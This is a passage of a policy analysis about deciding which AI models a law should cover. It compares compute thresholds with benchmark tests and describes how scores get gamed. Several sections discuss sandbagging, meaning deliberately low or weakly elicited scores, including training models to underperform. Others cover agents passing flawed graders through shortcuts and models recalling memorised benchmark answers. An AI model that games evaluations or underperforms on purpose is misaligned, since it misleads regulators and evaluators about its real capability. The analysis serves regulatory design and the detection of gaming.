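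GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 and, by these estimates, used about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how that could happen. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. New reasoning methods then improved the later stage so much that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training achieves the performance that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and data while it was under competitive pressure to release a model.

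GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though this is less certain than the table makes it look. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and its original estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would make GPT-4.5 the slightly smaller run. The order would now reverse only if the newer GPT-4.5 estimate were almost six times too high or the GPT-5 estimate were far too low. These figures also exclude experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop when experiments are included. The two models could therefore rank the other way round under a law that counted experiments.

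The next table applies several tests to all six models. The fixed test uses the 2024 reference and a 5-point margin. The "best of the day" test covers any model within 5 points of the highest score at the time. The 12-month window has no extra margin, because the year already serves as one.

| Model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Fixed 2024 reference | 12-month window at release | Best of the day at release | 12-month window in December 2026 |
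|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | Yes if the reference is near 135, narrowly no if it is 143 | Yes | Narrowly no | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | Only if the reference is near 135 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 | Probably no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrowly no |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

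The compute test probably misses GPT-5, the best of the five models in Epoch's table, and covers GPT-4.5, which was about 5 points behind o1 when it came out. Missing GPT-5 is a more serious failure than missing R1, because GPT-5 was the leading model from one of the largest AI companies.

The 12-month window covers all six models at release. Even Llama 4 Maverick qualifies, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 12 points higher, because the best model that had been available for a year was Claude 3 Opus, at 127. By December 2026, the best model that has been available for a year is Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, and GPT-5 falls out of scope by 3.5 points. That gap is within the usual error, so the outcome would depend on who has to prove similarity.

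SB 1047's actual wording might not have covered R1, although the table marks R1 "yes". The draft's test depended on what a developer could reasonably expect from the planned compute. In late 2024, few people would have expected 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a run of 10^26. R1 showed that it was possible, which made the expectation reasonable for the next developer. The clause might therefore have applied to R1's imitators but not to R1 itself, the first efficient model.

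### How far behind are the followers?

The width of a moving window matters most for open-weight models, which usually trail the leaders by several months and which nobody can withdraw after release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Both open models were well inside a 12-month window, but Ergo would have dropped out of a six-month window within a week.

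Other estimates of the average lag are similar. Epoch AI puts it at four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete in tests by the evaluation group METR.

The lag is longer on some measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached on Epoch's cybersecurity index six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If the private tests are the better guide, some of the strongest open models fall within a 12-month window by only a few months.

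The choice of index can change the answer for a single model just as much. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at release, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores about 4 points higher than o1-preview, and the first closed model to match R1 was o1, released less than seven weeks before it. A three-month window would therefore cover R1 on Epoch AI's index but exclude it on Raschka's.

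All these figures compare public releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a law's "state of the art" included models that companies use only internally, every follower would be further behind, and the regulator would need to know about the leading companies' unreleased models.

Drafters also can't simply convert a lag in months into a margin in points. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both figures can be right because scores rise in jumps, so an open model may match a closed one from four months earlier just as a much better closed model comes out. Drafters would therefore have to choose between "within four months of the frontier" and "within 8 points", because the two tests would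 cover different lists of models.

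## How are benchmark scores gamed?

Benchmark gaming means raising or lowering a score without a matching change in the model's capability. A developer selling a model wants a high score, because customers and investors compare models by their results. If a law covers models above a capability cutoff, a developer near the cutoff may want a low score instead. Almost all the research is about inflated scores, because no AI law has yet set its coverage threshold by benchmark score.

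### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files. They also pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers fine-tune on sets of questions and answers that resemble the test. Some people add test questions on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Any of these can raise a score, though only the deliberate additions are cheating.

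One way to measure the effect is to write a new version of an old test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of steps and similar answers. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they did little better than guessing, choosing correctly 22% of the time compared with the 20% expected by chance.

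A model that had learned the mathematics should do equally well on the old and new questions. Scores fell by as much as 8% on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every model size. Frontier models' scores barely changed. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test questions away from its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the old questions. On an easy test, contamination probably inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

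Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data, but the filters mostly look for matching text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) describes a search of the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded equivalents of test problems. The search found at least one equivalent for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming-contest site Codeforces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of these equivalents. The search also found about half the questions of a logic benchmark word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

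To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They estimated that such copies occur naturally at about this rate. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no copy in the data. In related experiments, the gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks. However, the search had found no copies of MuSR questions in Olmo's real data, so the experiment measures the possible effect of contamination, not its effect on any published score.

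### Practice for one kind of test

A developer can also train a model on the type of question in a benchmark without using the questions themselves. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models trained before and after November 2023. For the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on questions of each type, the gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

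On two benchmarks, newer models had no advantage over older ones until the questions were rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice format, after which the newer models scored much higher. They had probably become better at multiple-choice tests, since memorising particular answers would have helped them in either format.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found something similar in mathematics. Several fine-tuned versions of one model initially beat the original by an average of 27 points. After every version was trained on the benchmark's questions, with the answer to at most one of them, the lead almost disappeared. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning was real.

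Training a model on benchmark-style questions may not count as gaming, since students practise for exams and customers want models that can answer questions in the usual formats. For a law about misuse, it matters more that the model without this practice was more capable than its score suggested. If its weights are public, a user can cheaply train it on such questions.

Developers can aim at benchmarks even earlier, when they choose a model's training data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple selected web pages that resembled benchmark questions and trained over 500 models. Their method matched the scores of a strong alternative with 35% to 55% of the compute. Aiming at the standard benchmarks gave the best scores on those tests but weakened the models' broader abilities. When the researchers aimed at 39 other, more varied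 benchmarks, the models still did well on the standard ones. The same technique can therefore produce a model that is good mainly at the targeted tests or one that is better in general, depending on how many kinds of test the developer aims at. The largest of these models used about 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the American threshold, so the effect may differ in frontier models.

### Favourable reports and settings

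A developer who tests several versions of a model can publish only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each should get half the questions right on a 200-question test. Chance typically moves each score by about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 55.4% on average, a gain of more than 5 points. But versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the gain falls to about 1.7 points.

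Outsiders don't know how many versions of a model a developer tested or how closely the versions' scores were correlated. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead stopped being good evidence. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on a public leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming that nobody had selected the best of several versions.

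Choosing a different version of a model for each test would inflate scores further. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had done this.

A developer also chooses which competing models to include in a comparison and where to get their scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers had rerun the competing models under the same conditions as their own in only eight of the reports, and had copied some or all of the competing models' scores from elsewhere in 22. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, but it lets a developer test its own model under the best conditions and compare it with a model tested under worse ones.

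Test settings can matter a great deal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Most results also lacked some of the settings needed to repeat the test. The differences may be innocent, but they leave developers plenty of room to pick a favourable setup.

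### Passing without doing the task

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are especially vulnerable to gaming because a program usually has to decide whether the agent succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in the tasks, and seven had flaws in how they checked the results.

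One of the ten, τ-bench, includes airline customers who ask for impossible things, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, but the scoring program also accepted an empty answer, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Zhu and colleagues showed that such shortcuts exist but did not show that commercial models took them. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests may train it to find shortcuts by accident.

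### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified went from the standard test of AI coding to a discredited one in about eighteen months. Its tasks are real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects. A model is given the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests that it can't see. The original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500. AI developers soon quoted their results on the new version in almost every major release.

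By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the company's investigation, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the task description left out. In one case, the tests required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for fixes to separate problems.

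About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, slightly above the best models' existing scores. Some models passed anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that mentioned a requirement the task didn't state.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and it stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI competes with the other two developers and has an interest in which tests the industry uses, but its evidence was as damaging to its own model as to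 theirs.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of these tasks were too lenient, which would have raised scores, and others were too strict, which would have lowered them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the answers from the projects' saved histories.

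A law that named either benchmark would have needed amending within a year or two.

### How inflated scores distort coverage

Suppose a law covers any model that scores within 5 points of a reference model, which gets 80%. A weaker model would get 70% on fresh questions, but contamination of the size Spiesberger and colleagues measured raises its score to 80%. The test is then over-inclusive, because the law covers a model that is well below the reference.

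In 2024, some open models looked equal to GPT-4 on benchmarks, and critics of SB 1047 counted them as covered. The GSM1k results make it plausible that some of those scores overstated the models' ability. If contamination inflates the scores of weaker models but barely changes those of frontier models, it narrows the gap that a similarity test depends on.

Inflated scores can also cause a law to miss models it should cover. If the reference model's score is too high, an equally capable rival will seem less capable. A leading company that games a benchmark to impress customers could therefore help its competitors escape the law.

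Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of one inflated score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain of 10 percentage points near the middle of a benchmark's range corresponds to about 2 points of general capability if the benchmark is ARC-AGI and about 5 if it is WeirdML. If only one of ten equally weighted scores is inflated, the combined score rises by a tenth of that amount. Averaging doesn't help if the developer has trained for all ten tests.

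The problem gets worse as a benchmark ages. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that an old benchmark's useful information comes increasingly from the few questions that are still hard and uncontaminated.

### Reasons to want a low score

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a coverage test can give them a reason to want low ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes "sandbagging", in which a developer understates a model's capability, for instance to avoid safety regulation. The EU's AI Act already gives some developers a motive to do this, because low benchmark scores can help them rebut its presumption about models above its compute threshold.

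Low scores can be useful to a developer even without a legal threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, allows a developer to show that a weaker model is below a danger threshold by comparing it with a higher-scoring frontier model. This sensibly spares small companies an expensive trial with human volunteers, but it also means that a lower score saves them money.

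The simplest way to get a low score is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out a model's best performance. An evaluator can use a plain prompt, withhold tools or run the model with poor supporting software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on the benchmark improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its software, test environment and limits in February 2026. A developer that wanted a low score could have kept the old setup.

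A developer can also change a model's score by choosing how much computing effort to allow. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes five independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, it will succeed 92% of the time. The developer could advertise 92% and give the regulator 40%, and both figures would be accurate. A short limit on the model's reasoning can also lower its score, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in the European demonstration.

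The developer might also submit results from an early version and keep training, or leave out the test on which the model did best. A missing score is hard to interpret because the developer may never have run the test. The developer can even get a low score without doing anything special if the model hasn't practiced that type of task. When Wang and Heckel tested models on medical diagnosis, an unfamiliar type of task, the models scored poorly at first but were about as accurate as human doctors after practice.

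Intent is difficult to prove because few of these methods require a false statement and each has an innocent explanation, such as a small testing budget. Developers can also train a model to underperform on chosen tests, which would be more clearly deceptive but could be harder to detect.

The market limits this kind of gaming to some extent, because a company can't easily tell customers that its model rivals the best and tell a regulator that it doesn't, at least if both can see the same scores. The temptation to score low is probably greatest for a developer just above the cutoff whose customers care about something the official benchmarks don't measure. It is also strong for a company that uses its best model only internally and doesn't need high scores to attract customers.

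### What happens at other regulatory lines

Other industries provide better evidence of how companies behave near a legal threshold. Japan sets fuel-economy targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that cars clustered just above the weights at which the target became easier. They estimated that the rule led carmakers to make about 10% of vehicles heavier, by roughly 110 kilograms on average.

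The carmakers changed their actual cars to get lighter regulation, and an AI developer might do something similar to a model by holding back its training. But a benchmark score is harder to control than a car's weight, which a carmaker can set almost exactly. A developer can't predict a score to within a point or two, so it would have to stay well below the threshold to be safe. AI customers also pay for capability, so giving it up would usually cost more than adding some weight to a car.

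In France, many labour rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) compared different official records and concluded that many firms had under-reported their staff instead of staying small, which probably explains some of this pattern.

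AI developers could likewise build a weaker model or report a weaker one, and misreporting is easier. The French example is less helpful for detecting gaming, because economists there could see the clustering in data on thousands of firms. Only a few dozen AI models are near the frontier, so three or four just below a threshold could easily be a coincidence.

When an official test differs from ordinary use, a company may design its product to behave differently during the test, as Volkswagen did. Its diesel cars contained software that detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

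Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests to make its cars look better than they were, whereas a developer avoiding coverage would want its model to look worse. The developer has a similar opportunity to cheat, because it too controls the product and knows a good deal about the test. Volkswagen's fraud came to light after outside researchers measured emissions on ordinary roads. Researchers can make the same kind of check on any AI model that is on sale, but not on one its developer keeps for internal use.

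## What can a legal test do about gaming?

Lawmakers can make gaming harder, but researchers designed most known protections to stop developers from inflating their scores. Those protections may do little against a developer that wants a low score so that the law won't cover its model.

### Combining many tests

Averaging makes each benchmark matter less. Suppose a model gets 62, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80, 84 and 88 on ten benchmarks. Its mean score is 75, and so is its median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth scores. The table shows what happens if the developer lowers some of these scores by 30 points each.

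| Scores lowered by 30 points | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 75 |
| The worst one | 72 | 75 |
| The best one | 72 | 73 |
| The best five | 60 | 60 |

Lowering one of ten benchmark scores by 30 points lowers the mean by 3 points but does not change the median if that score was already in the bottom half. Once the developer lowers five scores this way, both measures fall by 15 points, so the median no longer gives extra protection.

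If the reference model also averages 75 and the law covers anything within 5 points of it, a developer can escape coverage by lowering its model's two best scores, which brings the mean to 69. If the law uses the median instead, the developer has to lower three scores. Pooling ten tests therefore raises the number of tests a developer has to game from one to two or three. This adds little protection if a single change, such as a short output limit, lowers all ten scores at once.

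*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to inflate its model's score to the top of the ranking. The calculation assumes, in the developer's favor, that training on a part raises the score there to 100% and does no harm elsewhere. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the typical model needed 16 subjects (28%) if the ranking used the mean and 23 (40%) if it used the median. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the figures were 13 and 12, so using the median doesn't reliably make rigging harder.

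For a coverage test, the mean score seems a better choice than the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all the tasks. The ranking by mean win rate was the hardest to game. A developer had to train on 78% of the MMLU subjects and 92% of the reasoning tasks, because a huge gain on one task counts no more than a narrow win over the same rivals. But a model's win rate also depends on which rivals it is compared with, so a company could enter or leave the law's scope because somebody else released a model. Win rates are probably easy to lower, too. Leading models often score within a few points of each other, so a small drop on every task could move one from the top of the list to near the bottom.

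Pooling also lets a regulator roughly predict a model's score on each test from its other scores. The regulator can then ask the developer to explain any result far below the prediction.

### Secret and frequently replaced tests

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a system of keeping questions secret until the evaluation, then publishing them and writing new ones for the next round. Outsiders can then check the old questions. The gap between a model's scores on public and secret questions in the same subject gives a rough measure of contamination.

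*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one. A private set is also hard to keep secret. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, so the evaluator must either replace the questions or run the model elsewhere. The evaluator must also retest the reference model on each new set.

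Keeping test questions secret does less to prevent deliberately low scores. It stops a developer from training a model to fail particular questions, but the developer can still lower the model's score on an unseen test by withholding tools or cutting its reasoning short.

Secrecy also does not fix a test that measures the wrong things. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks. Making the benchmarks private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction in most cases but moved them further away in a few, because the private versions gave credit for a different mix of skills. The simulation is weak evidence about a coverage test, because the paper treats it as a source of hypotheses and the simulated developers all wanted high scores.

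The main drawback of keeping test questions secret is that a developer has more trouble knowing in advance whether the law will cover its model. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing half of the questions for practice. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with public and private halves, ranked 47 model configurations in almost the same order on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. A developer could therefore have predicted its private result well from the public half. The agreement might weaken as the public half gets older and developers train on it, or once a legal duty depends on the result.

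*The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests keeping the live questions secret but publishing everything about how the institution works, including who governs it, how it writes questions and when it retires them. This would let a developer challenge the procedure without seeing the questions.

### Testing by someone other than the developer

If a regulator or independent evaluator runs the tests, the developer no longer chooses the prompts, the tools or the results to report. This makes it harder to inflate or deflate scores.

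Governments already test some models for hacking skill. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, partly by checking whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A 44-point gap is hard to dispute, but a dispute over whether two models are similar would usually involve a much smaller gap, and the details of the testing could decide it.

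An independent evaluator can also test a model badly, so the law needs to set a standard for elicitation. The standard should fix the tools, output limit, computing budget and number of attempts, and apply the same conditions to the reference model. One sensible rule would be to increase the effort until the score stops rising or a set budget runs out. The evaluator should also give each model some practice on the type of task, because without it a model can score far below its real ability. Few published results would meet such a standard, since only 13% of the documents that *Benchmark Contamination* examined reported how much effort went into elicitation.

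Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two unachievable for now. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. A company could still hand over a deliberately weakened version of its model, and an auditor might not notice unless the company was selling a better one.

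Independent testing is also the most expensive of these protections. It needs skilled staff, and it requires developers to give outsiders access to unreleased models, which they will resist for commercial and security reasons.

### One low score and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a law covers only models that reach a minimum score on each of several tests, a model can avoid coverage by failing one. SB 1047's first draft guarded against this with a residual clause that also covered models "of otherwise similar general capability".

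Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, shows what the clause could do. During training, the model became steadily better at attacking software, which nobody had intended. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the company's own hacking test, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and exercises and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

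If a law covered only models that scored at least 85% on this test and did well on nine others, it would cover the unfiltered version but not the released one, even though the released model is close to the frontier in general. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The residual clause would still cover K3.1 Pro.

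An average would have much the same effect here, since losing 9.5 points on one of ten tests lowers the mean by less than one point. The clause matters more in a law with separate minimums. It is vague about how many low scores a model may have and still be "otherwise similar", though drafters could set a number. Models with only a few low scores may become more common, because developers are learning to weaken specific skills more selectively. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual word fragments from the training data, instead of whole documents, could weaken a chosen skill just as much with less damage to others.

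Moonshot's cut wasn't gaming if it made the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether a real reduction should affect coverage depends on the law's purpose. A law meant only to address cyberattacks should leave out a model that can't help with them, but K3.1 Pro is far from that limited. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated attack exercises.

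A law based on general capability exists partly because nobody can list every danger in advance, so removing one danger is a poor reason to stop watching for others. It seems better to reward the removal with lighter duties. A developer that had sharply cut its model's hacking skill might have to run fewer cyber tests but would still report incidents. Lighter duties would give developers less reason to remove dangerous skills than a full exemption would. Moonshot made its cut without being offered an exemption, although one company's choice doesn't show what others would do.

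### Telling a real cut from a staged one

An evaluator can begin by using other tests of the same skill and giving the model better tools and more attempts. Moonshot's test, on which K3.1 Pro scored 81%, counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A single attempt would also score 81% if the model always solves the same tasks, but only about 43% if every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent. A regulator who compared a single-attempt score with Moonshot's three-attempt score could easily infer a cut that had not happened.

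If the score stays low under strong elicitation, the evaluator can train the model on some of the missing material and measure how much it takes to restore the skill. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text, and trained models with up to about a billion parameters on the rest. They then measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. The largest needed about 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, roughly 0.0005% of its original training. When they also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting medical text, it needed 2.1 million tokens.

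*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found filtering much more durable, and its models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining. The two studies used different subjects and measures of recovery, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Quick recovery shows that users could easily undo a removal, but it doesn't prove that the developer cheated. Glarou and Jaggi really had removed the medical documents, and their model still caught up almost at once. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model like K3.1 Pro, so a regulator should probably judge such a model by its score after a fixed amount of retraining. Evidence of the developer's honesty has to come from training records and from comparing the versions with and without the removal. Moonshot published scores for both versions, and a law could require the same from any developer that relies on a removal to avoid a duty.

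### Penalties and anti-avoidance rules

Some gaming is visible only in a developer's own files. A law could require the developer to submit every result it has on the official tests, disclose the settings, and have a senior officer certify that no stronger version exists. Penalties for false statements would deter developers from hiding their best models or results.

A duty to report capability scores truthfully has to apply before anyone knows whether the model is covered. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the ban applies only to developers above the law's compute threshold. If a law with a capability test likewise bound only covered developers, a false score that took a developer out of the law would also protect it from the penalty for lying.

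Developers can lower a model's score in many ways without making a false statement, and tax law has long dealt with a similar problem. Under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the Internal Revenue Code in 2010, a transaction can earn a tax benefit only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. A taxpayer who fails this test owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts.

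An AI law could likewise disregard a developer's choice that lowered a model's score unless the choice changed what people could do with the model and had a substantial purpose other than avoiding coverage. Moonshot's removal of hacking data would probably meet both conditions. An output limit that the developer used only in the official test would not, and the evaluator would run the test again without it. But purpose is hard to prove, and a small firm may use a cheap setup just to save money. The usual remedy should therefore be a new test, with fines reserved for concealment.

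### Using compute to limit the uncertainty

Most of these protections make a law harder to game by making it harder to predict which models the law will cover. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but it can't be sure how its model will score on secret questions under test settings chosen by someone else, or how an official will judge its motives. If every developer faced the whole procedure, this uncertainty would be a good reason to keep a plain compute threshold.

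Using training compute as a first screen can spare most developers that uncertainty. For example, a law could leave out models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP and cover those above 10^26 unless the developer shows they are weak. Only models between the two figures would need a capability test to bring them into scope. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 would fall in this middle range. Developers would also know before training whether to expect a test.

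The lower figure would need regular revision as training methods improve. *Legal Considerations* cites a cautionary example from the 1990s, when US export controls defined supercomputers by their theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. A screen based on compute would also miss distilled models, so the law should require them to take the capability test regardless of how much compute their own training used.

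In the middle range, most developers could use practice questions to estimate how far they were from the cutoff, and the law could delay the duties until the regulator had made a decision. A developer within a few points of the cutoff still couldn't be sure of the result, but measurement error would make that true even if nobody gamed the tests.

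## Is user preference a better measure of frontier status?

In his 2024 commentary on SB 1047, Mowshowitz wrote that "the real benchmark is user preference". He meant that an inflated benchmark score wouldn't make an open model similar to GPT-4 if people still preferred GPT-4.

There is a good case that user preference is the better measure. Users ask whatever they need that day, so a developer can't collect the questions in advance. Most of the questions have no answer key that could leak into the training data. Training a model on multiple-choice tests does little to improve the help it gives with a letter to a landlord, and users who find a model worse than they expected from its scores can switch to another.

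A regulator could measure user preference by votes in blind comparisons or by each model's number of users. Votes measure capability more closely, though style also affects them, while user numbers mostly measure reach.

### How votes become ratings

A preference leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a free website run by the research organisation LMSYS. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The site picks the pair, so visitors can't choose to vote on a particular company's models. By 22 November 2026, the site had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for ordinary text chat (Arena,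 2026).

Simply counting wins would favour a model that had met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each AI model a rating. If one model leads another by d points, its predicted chance of winning a vote is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same kind of curve as in item response theory, except that a rival model takes the place of the test. The fitted ratings likewise predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time.

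Small leads take many votes to establish. When two models are equally good, chance typically moves the win rate over n votes away from one half by 0.5/√n, and 95% of results fall within 1.96 times that distance. A 20-point rating lead gives a win rate of 52.9%, which falls outside that range only after about 1,200 votes.

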